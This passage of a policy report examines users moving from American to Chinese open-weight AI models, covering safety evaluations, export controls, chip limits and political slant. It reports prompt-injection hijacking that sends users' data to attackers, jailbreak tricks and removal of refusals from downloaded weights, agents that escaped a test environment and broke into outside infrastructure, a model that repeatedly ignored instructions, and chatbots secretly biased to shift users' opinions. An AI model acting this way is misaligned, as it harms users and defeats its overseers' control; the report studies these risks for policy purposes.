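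Safety here means stopping a model from helping with serious harm, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons, and stopping outsiders from turning a user's AI agent against the user. Political content control is separate, though Chinese tests combine the two.

### Safety and political control

Under the Chinese chatbot standard described earlier, models should refuse at least 95% of 500 test questions, but those questions cover only socialist values and discrimination. A company could meet that threshold without testing whether its model would help someone break into a computer network, so a good result is weak evidence that the model would refuse to help.

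China's main document on the larger dangers is the AI Safety Governance Framework. TC260, the committee behind the first version of the chatbot test, issued it in September 2024 and revised it a year later. The revised version covers misuse of knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, loss of human control over AI, and flaws that spread through open-source models. However, the framework is guidance and has no pass marks like the ones for political questions.

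American evaluators have also mixed politics with safety. In September 2025, CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, listed both censorship and security shortcomings as risks of using DeepSeek. Its later *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) covers the model's abilities, safeguards and resistance to attackers, but not its politics. In an August letter to the Commerce Department, the congressman Ro Khanna (2026) objected that CAISI no longer publishes its results on how Chinese models manipulate content. The newer reports make it easier to judge safety alone, but give the public less evidence about propaganda.

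### What each kind of supplier can do

| Protection | Closed model | Open-weight model on its developer's own service | Downloaded copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests before release | Depends on the developer | Depends on the developer | Same tests, which miss any later changes to the copy |
| Monitoring of use | Developer | Developer | Only whoever runs the copy |
| Repair of a weak safeguard | Reaches every user | Reaches every user of the service | Only if the person running it installs a new version |
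| Withdrawal | Possible within hours | Possible for the service | Impossible |

The Chinese traffic in Vercel's figures belongs in the middle column, so the developers could monitor those requests if they wanted to. A firm that moves from Claude to DeepSeek's official service replaces Anthropic's safeguards with whatever safeguards DeepSeek applies.

The safeguards on closed models fail too. British government testers found a way to get prohibited answers from GPT-5.5 on every malicious cyber request they tried, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. OpenAI then updated its safeguards for all users at once, which nobody can do for downloaded copies of a model. However, a configuration problem kept the testers from confirming that the final version worked. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI also lost control of agents it was evaluating, which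 escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's infrastructure, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

Independent graders still rate the leading American companies above DeepSeek. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks, graded nine AI companies in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). Anthropic came first with 2.66, a C+, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). DeepSeek got an F, but so did the American company xAI and France's Mistral. A foreign buyer who left Anthropic for Mistral after the June order would also have moved to a much lower-graded supplier.

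The grades measure how companies behave, not whether any particular model is safe. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) explains that seven outside reviewers based them largely on public documents and a survey. DeepSeek and Alibaba did not answer the survey. A company that tests its models carefully but publishes nothing would get a low grade, so DeepSeek's F may partly reflect secrecy.

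Z.ai has recently become more open about these risks. When it released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, it published no results on the model's hacking ability, safeguards or resistance to hijacking, as CAISI noted. In the model card for the next version, GLM-5.3, the company describes how it tested the model's ability to write exploits, which are programs that take advantage of software flaws.

Z.ai also launched GLM-5.3 on its own service on 14 August and held back the weights for about two weeks, citing safety. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy on AI safety, told Baptista and Chen of Reuters that he knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese laboratory had publicly given safety as its reason for delaying a release. Baptista and Chen describe three layers of protection: screening risky requests, monitoring the model's work and training the model to reject malicious tasks. Only the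 training is part of the weights, so someone who downloads GLM-5.3 doesn't get the screening or monitoring.

### CAISI's tests of Chinese models

CAISI's newest results on a Kimi model are preliminary and come from July 2026, when it tested Kimi K3 with the UK's AI Security Institute. CAISI (2026) reported that the model's safeguards did not stop it from trying to write exploits or attack simulated networks. The two organizations ran only a limited set of hacking tests because of Kimi K3's hosting setup, and they didn't test hijacking.

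An attacker can hijack an agent by hiding instructions in something it will read, such as an email or a web page. In CAISI's example, the agent then sends the user's private data to the attacker. Hijacking is a danger even to customers who would never misuse a model themselves, such as a firm that lets a cheap model read its staff's email.

In its July report on GLM-5.2, CAISI tested both kinds of protection and compared the model with others, including DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6. CAISI gave each model tasks in a simulated office with email, a calendar and documents, then planted the most effective of 31 publicly known attacks. None of these hijacked GLM-5.2. CAISI also used an automated system that continually generated new attacks for each model. GLM-5.2 withstood more of these than the other open-weight models did, but fewer than the closed American models.

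GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 requests that stated a malicious purpose, even when CAISI added the best of 30 known tricks for getting past refusals. But it refused none of the ten exploit-writing tasks that CAISI gave it without stating such a purpose. It also answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models, though fewer than the other Chinese models. DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6 therefore have weaker protection than GLM-5.2 on biology, and probably on hijacking as well.

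In September 2025, CAISI had also found older DeepSeek models more vulnerable to hijacking than leading American models. GLM-5.2's good result shows that an open-weight model doesn't have to be easy to hijack, and that a developer can improve its models' protection within a year. A business that moved from Claude to GLM-5.2 lost much less protection against hijacking than one that moved to DeepSeek.

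CAISI's comparison of safeguards is somewhat uneven. It tested the American models with all the filters that ordinary customers get, but ran the Chinese models on its own servers without adding any. This fairly tests a downloaded copy, but it may make the Chinese models' safeguards look weaker than they are on their developers' own services. However, CAISI did not test versions whose refusals someone had deliberately removed, so it calls its misuse results a lower bound.

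CAISI is also part of the US government, which competes with China. NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, which uses the centre's new name, says the centre will evaluate "adversary" systems and help ensure American dominance of international standards. CAISI therefore has a reason to find fault with Chinese models, and it chooses which tests to run and publish. The favourable hijacking result for GLM-5.2 is some evidence that it doesn't publish only the results that suit the US government.

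Groups outside the American government have reached similar conclusions about misuse. The nonprofit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or risky biology tasks it was given, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test on it. Researchers at Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, found that simple techniques usually got past GLM-5.3's safeguards (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, 2026).

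### Why nobody can recall a released model

Nobody can recall a downloaded copy of a model, because it runs without any contact with the developer. Moonshot can publish a safer version of Kimi K3, but nobody has to install it, and someone who wants the old version for a harmful purpose has good reason to keep it.

Monitoring fails for the same reason. Anthropic can check requests to Claude for signs of an attack and close the account, but requests to a downloaded copy of a model never reach its developer. eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* points out that organisations running GLM-5.2 themselves have to handle access controls, logging and testing. Some organisations, such as banks, may do this as carefully as Anthropic would, but criminals won't.

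A downloaded copy of a model keeps its trained refusals at first, but people can weaken them with much the same methods that remove political refusals, and the developer can't prevent this. The UK's AI Security Institute calls the result "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

One developer's caution doesn't solve this, since users can turn to another. *Red Lines* (2026), an American report on national security, counts at least seven Chinese developers that release strong models with open weights. If Z.ai stopped publishing weights, people could still download its GLM-5.3 and whatever Moonshot or Alibaba released next.

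The power to withdraw a model also drove some buyers to look for alternatives after the June order. A foreign company may want a backup that no government can switch off, but then nobody could switch it off if it turned out to be dangerous. A supplier that keeps the power to withdraw a model could still promise notice or a right of appeal to customers who fear a political cut-off.

### A break-even calculation

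A restriction that makes one model safer can still increase total harm if enough people leave for a more dangerous one. Suppose every user of a model initially causes the same average amount of harm. A restriction cuts that harm by a fraction r for those who stay, while a share d moves to another model because of the restriction. Each person who moves then causes m times the original harm. Compared with a starting level of 1, total harm becomes

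d × m + (1 − d)(1 − r)

The restriction reduces total harm only if this is below 1. When m is greater than 1, that happens as long as

d < r / (m − 1 + r)

If a restriction cuts harm from users who stay by 30% (r = 0.3), and users who leave move to a model that doubles their harm (m = 2), total harm rises when more than 0.3 / 1.3, or about 23%, of users leave. These values are invented.

The invented example in the first section produced a displacement rate of about 37% when the foreign model was nearly as good, and about 4% when it was much weaker. With these values of r and m, total harm would rise by 18% in the first case and fall by 25% in the second. The same rule could therefore reduce harm while foreign models are much weaker and increase it once they have nearly caught up.

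Nobody has measured m for real users, and the test results don't give its value because refusal rates don't measure harm. A refused attacker may rephrase the request or find the information elsewhere. A model that helps every attacker but is bad at hacking may also do less damage than a highly skilled one that refuses most of them.

The formula also assumes that everyone who uses a model is equally dangerous, which is false. If ten of 1,000 users cause all the harm and only those ten move, d is 1% but total harm doubles. If the other 990 move and the ten stay, d is 99% but total harm still falls by 30%. A better version of d would be the share of the original harm caused by the people who move.

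Restrictions meant to stop misuse are especially likely to drive away the people who intend it. A programmer who builds web pages may never get a refusal from Claude, but someone planning an attack would get many. Security professionals who test their own company's defences would be refused too, so a strict safeguard can push useful work towards open-weight models along with harmful work.

### How much difference the move makes

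Most people who have moved to Chinese models seem to want cheap coding, summaries or customer service. Their move therefore adds little to the risk of misuse, however many tokens they use, and attackers can get the weights whether or not these customers switch. Switching does expose the customers to hijacking, and their spending may help Chinese developers improve their models.

The gap in ability also limits the damage. In the July tests, CAISI and its British partner gave Kimi K3 41 tasks that involved known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser. Kimi never ran code of its choice, the most serious outcome, while the best models did so on an average of 20 tasks. On a simulated company network, Kimi completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the best closed models. The network had no active defenders, so a real one would probably have been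 harder to attack.

Those comparisons used closed models with some of their safeguards switched off. Ordinary customers can't use the full hacking ability of these models, so a would-be attacker has to choose between a strong model that often refuses and a weaker one that rarely does. The weaker model may well be more useful to the attacker.

A gap of some months also delays the danger without removing it. GLM-5.2's hacking ability was close to that of Claude Opus 4.6, which came out only four months earlier. Defenders can use the delay to find flaws. Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to its Mythos model, and they found more than 10,000 flaws in important software before similar models became widely available, according to Fasano and colleagues. But the delay helps only if people repair those flaws and install the updates.

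GLM-5.3 has already narrowed the gap. Japan's AI safety institute found it more than twice as capable as its predecessor at writing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reported that the security firm Irregular tested the model on 13 simulated multi-stage attacks. GLM-5.3 completed three of them at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model. In separate tests, it repeatedly ignored instructions, which could worry even a customer with harmless aims.

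Defenders of open-weight models reply, with some justification, that anyone can examine them. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own computers without needing a service from Z.ai. But to measure the American models' full ability, it needed versions with some safeguards disabled, which the public can't get. UK AISI, the British institute, also planned to run its usual tests on Kimi K3 once Moonshot released the weights.

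Inspectors can warn people about a flaw, but they can't remove it from copies already in use. Inspection is therefore most useful before a release, when the developer can still change its mind. Z.ai's two-week delay would have been more useful if the company had let outsiders test the weights during that time and agreed to wait for the results.

### Whether competition weakens safety rules

Users who leave can also affect those who stay, if American companies loosen their own rules to win customers back. A company that holds back a model bears the full cost in lost sales, and it prevents less harm if a rival has already released something similar.

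Some safety policies explicitly allow developers to adjust their requirements in response to competitors. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework lets the company do so if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Anthropic's October 2024 Responsible Scaling Policy had a similar clause, on the reasoning that its model would add little to a danger that a rival had already created.

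These clauses can be reasonable. If everyone can already download a model that writes exploits, keeping a less capable closed model off the market protects nobody. But a company that wants to relax a rule has an incentive to describe its rival's model as comparable. A released model can also never be made safer, so one careless release could permanently lower the standard for everyone.

Axios reported on 7 July 2026 that laboratories have been retreating from their safety pledges. Chinese competition is unlikely to be the main cause. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 came out after that date, and GLM-5.2 only three weeks before it. The American companies also compete fiercely with each other, so they would have reasons to hurry even without Chinese competitors. Earlier Chinese models may have added to the pressure, but the timing can't show how much.

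Z.ai, by contrast, became more careful that summer even as it gained customers and market share. Between June and August it went from publishing nothing about hacking risks to delaying a release because of them. It may have done so because GLM-5.3 was more dangerous than its predecessor, or because American officials had been discussing a ban on Chinese models weeks earlier.

OpenAI's public position also changed. In July, while officials were considering a ban, its president, Greg Brockman, welcomed more models. On 17 August he warned that open-weight models with near-leading hacking skills would "significantly accelerate the threat landscape", and linked to the launch page for GLM-5.3. OpenAI would gain from limits on its cheaper rivals, but it could also use this warning to justify relaxing its own rules. If it does, its policy commits it to saying so publicly, and that statement would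 give outsiders much better evidence of a link than the timing of releases.

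## What migration means for export controls

US export controls on chips slow the move to Chinese models by limiting the computing power that Chinese companies have for training models and serving customers. Export controls on the models themselves can speed up that move, because they limit whom American companies can serve.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs most export controls, first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), the government first enforced an export control on access to a model in June 2026, with the order that took Fable 5 offline.

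### How a prompt became an export

BIS sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, which it can use to tell a single company, privately and with immediate effect, that it needs a licence. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the letter covered both sending the two models abroad and releasing them to foreign nationals inside the United States.

The part about foreigners in the United States relies on the "deemed export" rule. Under this rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person there counts as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. If a Seattle firm shows a controlled chip design to a Canadian engineer in its own office, that counts as an export to Canada. American citizens and permanent residents don't count as foreign.

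The rule could apply to Anthropic's own foreign employees who work with the model's weights. It fits customers much less well, because they send a prompt and get an answer without seeing the weights. Harvard Law Review calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat that exchange as a release of the model's technology. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three BIS opinions (2009, 2011 and 2014) that remote use of cloud software is not an export. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests its members thought BIS lacked that power.

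The government has two plausible replies. Rozenshtein suggests that some of a model's answers might be controlled technology, such as those containing information needed to build a cyberweapon. But the June letter named whole models, not dangerous kinds of answers. Officials could also argue that access gives away part of the technology, because a rival can train its own model on the answers. Harvard Law Review objects that the deemed-export rule doesn't cover object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, even though people can reverse-engineer the program from it.

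Commerce cited two legal grounds. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other concerns military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, so it is an odd basis for restricting every foreigner in the world. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June. A week later, Commerce told Anthropic it no longer needed a licence, even for deemed exports, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). The courts may therefore never decide whether the order was legal.

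The government could try this again. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told a House committee in July that such letters don't need formal approval from other departments. He also warned that BIS could restrict a company's models if the company skips the new voluntary process for showing models to the government before release, as S&P Global (2026) reported.

The possibility of another order also creates work for customers. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises companies to find out which foreign employees can reach such models, including through software that sends requests automatically. A multinational that runs a downloaded Chinese model probably wouldn't need these checks, so the risk makes American models slightly more work to use even when no order is in force.

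### The rule that exempted open weights

In January 2025, under the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. It placed no new limits on access through apps and APIs, which the June order later restricted.

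The rule also exempted open-weight models. BIS judged that the best of them were weaker than the best closed models, and that their benefits to researchers and small companies outweighed the risks for the time being.

Another exemption covered any closed model less powerful than the best open-weight one. BIS reasoned that nobody would bother to steal a weaker model when they could download a stronger one. The exemption would have covered more models as open-weight models improved. If officials had judged the Chinese model Kimi K3 to be the most powerful open-weight model, American companies could have exported the weights of every weaker closed model without a licence.

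The rule never took effect in practice. The Bureau of Industry and Security announced in May 2025 that it would drop the rule, and its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinded it in November 2026.

### What the law says about foreign substitutes

The exemption addressed a problem that American export law calls foreign availability, which means that a comparable product exists abroad, beyond the reach of American controls. The Export Administration Act of 1979 directed the president not to control goods that foreigners could freely get elsewhere in sufficient quantity and comparable quality, but it allowed the president to make exceptions for national security.

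The 2018 law that now governs export controls is weaker on this point. The U.S. Code's *Statement of policy* says that controls one country alone imposes on widely available items "generally are less effective", and requires officials to consider the effect on American competitiveness. The U.S. Code's *Requirements to Identify and Control the Export of Emerging and Foundational Technologies*, which Commerce cited in June, also requires officials to consider foreign development and how well controls work. Neither provision forbids a control just because a foreign substitute exists.

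Companies can still ask for a formal review under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign Availability Determination Procedures and Criteria*. A foreign substitute has to pass four tests, which are hard to apply to AI models such as Kimi K3, released by Moonshot five weeks after Fable 5.

| Test | Kimi K3 as a substitute for Fable 5 in July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Foreigners can actually get it | Yes, in many countries |
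| It comes from a non-American source | Yes, though the White House says Moonshot built it off the back of Fable |
| Its quality is comparable | Perhaps for everyday work, but not for advanced hacking |
| There is enough of it | Doubtful, because Moonshot was short of computing power |

The procedure would have been little use to Anthropic. It applies only to items controlled for national security purposes, and it is unclear whether a letter to one company about military-intelligence users qualifies. The Commerce secretary has four months to decide, while the June order lasted 18 days. Even if a company proves its case, the president can keep the control in place. The regulation's list of "controlled countries" still includes Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, which joined NATO in 2004.

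### Encryption and satellites

The economic argument against such controls is that if foreigners can buy an equally good product elsewhere, a control takes sales from American companies without denying anyone the technology. The lost revenue could have paid for research, so the control may also erode the country's lead. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* warns of both problems. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) applies the argument to the June restrictions and says they could shift foreign sales to Chinese developers.

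Encryption software in the 1990s supports only half of this argument. The United States treated strong encryption as a weapon, so companies usually exported versions with short, 40-bit keys. In 1995, a French student broke a message protected by one of these keys in about eight days. By June 1999, researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries, at least 167 of which used strong encryption. The export controls did not keep strong encryption from foreigners who wanted it.

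President Clinton's 1996 order on encryption set aside the foreign-availability rules. According to a note in the U.S. Code, the government did this because it could not argue publicly about foreign products without revealing secrets. It dropped most of the export restrictions in January 2000.

There is much less evidence that American companies lost the mass market. Market shares are hard to define, since most people got encryption inside other software, and many of the 805 products sold very little. Foreigners mostly kept using American browsers such as Netscape and Internet Explorer, with weaker encryption. Ordinary users couldn't see how long their browser's key was, much as chatbot users may not notice a deflection. The people who most needed strong encryption were probably the ones who looked for alternatives.

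Commercial satellites fit the argument better. Congress worried that American companies investigating failed launches had helped China improve its rockets. In March 1999, the United States moved commercial satellites to the State Department's list of weapons, which slowed licensing and tightened the rules on American parts. European manufacturers responded by building satellites without controlled American parts.

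*The Economist* reported in 2008 that American companies had averaged 83% of the commercial satellite market before the change and 50% after it, citing the trade publication *The Space Review*. Export rules can't have caused the whole drop, because the telecoms crash of the early 2000s cut demand and European companies were improving anyway. Companies also order few satellites each year, so a few contracts can shift the shares. The rules partly achieved their aim, since for years most satellites with American parts couldn't fly on Chinese rockets. Congress allowed the government to relax the rules in 2013, and most commercial satellites came off the weapons list the next year, but the ban on exports to China remained.

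### Faster to leave, and faster to return

AI customers can find a substitute within weeks, whereas foreign satellite makers needed years to win customers. *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (Gordon, 2026) reports Moonshot's claim that K3 performed "competitively" with Fable 5. Anastasios Angelopoulos, who runs the model-comparison site Arena, told Chan and O'Brien that restricting an American model "can immediately create an opening for a Chinese competitor" (*Meet the American techies who don’t care where ‘good enough’ AI models*, 2026).

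But customers can return just as quickly, as they did when Fable 5 came back. A developer can change models in an afternoon, so a short control on one model should do less lasting damage than the satellite rules did, because an airline can't swap a satellite in orbit for an American one when the rules change. Government contracts and models adapted to a local language are more like satellites, because customers may keep them for years.

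AI also differs from encryption in that the best foreign products have not caught up. Good foreign encryption programs were as strong as American ones, but Kimi K3 was still far behind the best closed models at advanced hacking in the July tests described earlier. A control limited to that kind of ability could still deny foreigners something they can't get elsewhere.

### The case for a short delay

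Supporters of controls can accept that foreign models will catch up and still want to gain a few months. BIS argued in the Diffusion Rule that a gradual release gives people time to understand each generation of models and develop protections before its weights spread. A single theft of the weights could be impossible to undo, because thieves can copy them anywhere. That risk is a better argument for guarding weights than for cutting off customers, whose access a company can withdraw later.

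A delay is most useful if defenders get the model first. On 26 June, the government let selected American organisations that run or protect critical infrastructure use Mythos 5, while Fable 5 stayed offline for everyone else. For a few days, those defenders had a tool that ordinary attackers lacked. Foreign defenders did not get access, though a better-designed system could include them.

Whether a delay is worth the cost depends mostly on how many attackers have a good substitute:

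benefit of delay = months gained × monthly harm without the control × share of harm from attackers who have no substitute

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model would cause $200 million of damage a month, and that a control delays this by three months but costs $300 million in lost business. If 80% of the damage would come from attackers with no equally good alternative, the control prevents $480 million of damage and is worth the cost. If a foreign release cuts that share to 20%, the control prevents only $120 million of damage and does more harm than good.

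The lost business may be small if the control covers only the most capable model. Curt Meinhold, a technology executive who uses DeepSeek, told Chan and O'Brien that "90 plus percent" of users don't need Mythos or Fable. The June order also did little measurable damage to Anthropic's sales. Both points support narrow, brief controls, but not controls on cheaper models, which far more people use and which Chinese companies can replace more easily.

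### How chip limits slow migration

Kimi K3 attracted more users than Moonshot could serve. On 19 July, three days after the launch, the company stopped selling new consumer subscriptions. TechNode's *Kimi K3 overwhelms capacity just days after launch, suspends new consumer subscriptions* (2026) reported that requests had nearly used up Moonshot's computing capacity within 48 hours. Moonshot reserved its capacity for existing subscribers and planned to reopen sign-ups gradually as capacity grew, according to Caixin's *Tech Brief (Jul. 20)* (2026).

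Such a limit can matter more than users' preferences. In the invented example in the first section, completely withdrawing model A raised the share of users on its near-equal foreign rival from 12% to 95%, a displacement rate of 83%. If the rival had enough chips for only 30% of users, displacement could not exceed 18%.

It is unclear how much of Moonshot's shortage came from American controls, since a popular launch can overwhelm any company. But the controls make the shortage harder to fix. Moonshot is planning a much larger model, K4, and needs more of Nvidia's restricted Blackwell chips to train it, according to The Information's *Chinese AI Startup Moonshot Seeks More Nvidia Blackwell Chips for Next Model*.

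Open weights weaken this constraint. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, in Scientific American, points out that an open model lets its developer benefit from other companies' computing power. Once the weights are public, a hosting company in Texas or Frankfurt can run K3 on chips that Moonshot can't buy. Chip controls therefore restrict Chinese companies' own services more than the use of their models. They also give those companies a reason to keep publishing weights, because a Chinese developer with a closed model would have to serve every customer itself.

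Chinese companies can also rent computing power abroad. The BIS rule of November 2026 targets this by restricting chip exports to foreign data centres that remotely supply large amounts of computing power to companies based in China and other countries under American arms embargoes. It also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk that buyers will pass them on. Companies with sales under way have 90 days to get the new licences, according to CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips* (2026).

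The rule's stated aim is to stop Chinese companies from training advanced models, but it could also leave them with fewer chips to serve foreign users. The rule does not appear to stop an American or European host from running K3 for its own customers.

Washington has not applied export controls consistently. BIS approved licences for more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for China between December 2025 and May 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). The records list the chips as "Approved, not shipped", so they don't show that Chinese companies received any. If the chips arrive, Chinese developers could serve many more of the users who might switch to them after a future access cut-off.

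### Whether Chinese models depend on American ones

The case for model controls is stronger if Chinese developers need American models to build their own. Chan and O'Brien report that on 22 July the Trump administration said Moonshot had secretly used Fable to build K3, though it did not necessarily accuse the company of breaking the law. Beijing calls such accusations "groundless". American security agencies have made similar claims about six Chinese companies, as described earlier.

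The dates limit how much Fable 5 could have contributed to K3. The public could use Fable 5 for only about 19 days before K3 came out, from 9 to 12 June and again from 1 July. Training the weights of an advanced model takes several months or more, according to the Diffusion Rule, so Moonshot must have done most of that work before Fable 5 was public. Fable 5's answers could still have improved K3 during its later training, which can be much shorter. Moonshot could also have used answers from older Claude models, which had been available for longer.

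How much Chinese models depend on American ones matters for foreign availability, and BIS asks applicants in its procedure how far the foreign product is based on American technology. If Chinese models stopped improving without American models' answers to learn from, cutting off access to American models would also slow the Chinese substitutes. If they kept improving, the cutoff would mainly cost American companies sales.

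Even if copying matters, a ban on all foreigners is a crude way to stop it. Anthropic already refuses customers in China, and the accused companies are said to get in through resellers and false accounts. Better identity checks and limits on suspicious bulk use would target those companies more directly than a ban that also shuts out Canadian engineers. The June order stopped new copying of Fable 5 for 18 days, but only because Anthropic switched the model off for everyone.

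### Selling American AI abroad

While restricting some exports, the US government is trying to keep foreign users on American technology. President Trump ordered the creation of the American AI Exports Program in July 2025, and the Commerce Department launched it that October. One of its aims is to make other countries less dependent on AI from America's adversaries, according to Baker Botts' *U.S. Launches American AI Exports Program*.

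Groups of companies propose "full-stack" packages, which combine chips, data, models, security and applications for a particular field, such as health care. A foreign ministry could then buy a working system instead of assembling one from separate suppliers. In the choice model, this lowers the cost of switching to an American product.

Companies submitted 78 applications to the American AI Exports program, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps of the American AI Exports* (2026). The application period ran from 1 April to 30 June 2026. During its last three weeks, the Commerce Department was inviting companies to export American models while barring Anthropic from exporting two of the best. In November, the department chose 33 groups, including one with the software company Salesforce, and offered them priority in export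 reviews, according to *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026). "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the government's new term for AI.

Faster reviews help with delays, but a buyer who remembers June may care more about whether the model will stay available. Promising notice before any cut-off, or continued service for existing customers, would address that fear more directly.

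Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It’s Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, warn that the programme could approve deals that companies would have made anyway. A good measure of its success would therefore be how many buyers chose an American package over a Chinese one because of the government's help, which the number and value of the deals can't show. Similarly, the number of people who leave a restricted model can't show how many left because of the restriction.

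Chip sales alone may not keep users on American models. In November, the Commerce Department (2026) announced a deal to allow Qatar to import tens of billions of dollars' worth of advanced American chips. Unless the terms forbid it, a data centre there could use those chips to run Kimi or Qwen.

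## What the spread of Chinese models does to values abroad

If a data centre in Qatar runs Qwen, some of the answers people get there will reflect China's content rules. This slant can change a user's opinion only if the user asks a question where it shows and accepts the answer without checking it.

### The steps from slant to influence

The number of people a slanted model influences is roughly

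people influenced = users × share who ask where the slant shows × share who don't check × share whose views change

In an invented example, 100,000 people in a country of one million use a Chinese chatbot. If 5% of them ask about a subject on which its answers are slanted, such as Tibet, 80% of that group don't check the answer, and 5% of those who don't check change their minds, the chatbot influences 200 people, or one in 5,000 residents. If schools used the same chatbot for history lessons and half of its users got slanted answers, the number would rise to 2,000. These estimates may be too high, because people who ask about Tibet often have firm views already.

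The first step clearly happens, since many people in Russia and several African countries already use DeepSeek. Much less is known about what share of that use concerns politics. OpenRouter's traffic leans heavily towards programming, and the Chinese survey of what people do with AI didn't separate political questions from others. Persuasion experiments don't show how often people raise politics themselves, because the researchers assign participants a political topic.

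### Where the slant shows

How often Chinese propaganda appears in a model's answers depends heavily on the language of the question. *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment)* (2025) compared 1,200 answers from DeepSeek-R1 in each language with the same number from OpenAI's o3-mini-high. In simplified Chinese, the script used in mainland China, 6.83% of DeepSeek's answers and 4.83% of OpenAI's contained Chinese propaganda. In English, only one of DeepSeek's answers and two of OpenAI's did.

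The total amount of slant in a Chinese model overstates the effect of switching to it, because the user's previous model can also give slanted answers. Per 1,000 of these questions in Chinese, DeepSeek would give about 68 slanted answers and the OpenAI model 48, so a user who switched to DeepSeek would get about 20 more. In English, the switch would add none. More sensitive questions would give a larger difference, as in the CEIAS test, where Kimi often turned English answers about other countries into answers about China.

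A model's slant can also show in which people it describes favourably. Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, asked 19 models to describe 3,991 politically relevant people in the six official UN languages. In a new conversation, each model then judged from its own description how favourable the writer was to the person. The researchers used this indirect method because models answer inconsistently when asked directly for their opinions.

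Chinese models questioned in Chinese were more favourable to Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders than American models questioned in English. The American models were more favourable to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists. This comparison changes both the model's origin and the language, so it shows the largest gap a user might see. Origin and language each produced broadly similar divisions on their own. Pan and Xu found that origin mattered more than language for refusals.

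Models from the same country also differed widely. Baidu's model, made mainly for the Chinese market, was more favourable to figures associated with central planning, while Alibaba's Qwen was more favourable to those associated with sustainability and disadvantaged groups. Among the American models, Google's Gemini leaned towards progressive figures and xAI's Grok towards supporters of national sovereignty. If a country switches from American to Chinese models, the change in the values its users encounter therefore depends largely on which models they use.

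The study has two weaknesses that matter here. The models graded their own descriptions, and a model biased toward a leader may rate a flattering description as neutral. The models also date from 2024, although the study was later published in the journal *npj Artificial Intelligence*, according to Dolan's *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators* (2026).

### Whether slanted answers change opinions

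Several experiments have found that people's views move towards those of a biased chatbot. For *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024), Fisher, Feng and colleagues recruited 299 American Democrats and Republicans and gave each person a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5, without saying which. They made the biased versions just by adding hidden instructions to each message.

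In one task, participants asked about obscure subjects such as covenant marriage, which is harder to dissolve than ordinary marriage. On subjects that liberals usually support, people who used the conservative model had about four times the odds of shifting further right as people who used the neutral one. This held for participants from both parties.

In the other task, participants divided a city's budget, discussed it with the chatbot and then divided it again. They moved money towards the chatbot's priorities even when these conflicted with their own party's.

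| Average change in share of the budget (percentage points) | Education | Welfare | Public safety | Veterans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats with the conservative model | −5.7 | −2.7 | +3.0 | +5.5 |
| Republicans with the liberal model | +5.0 | +3.4 | −6.6 | −1.8 |

Each combination of party and model had only about 50 people, so the exact effect sizes are uncertain. People may also be happy to adjust a city budget on advice, especially when they have no stake in it.

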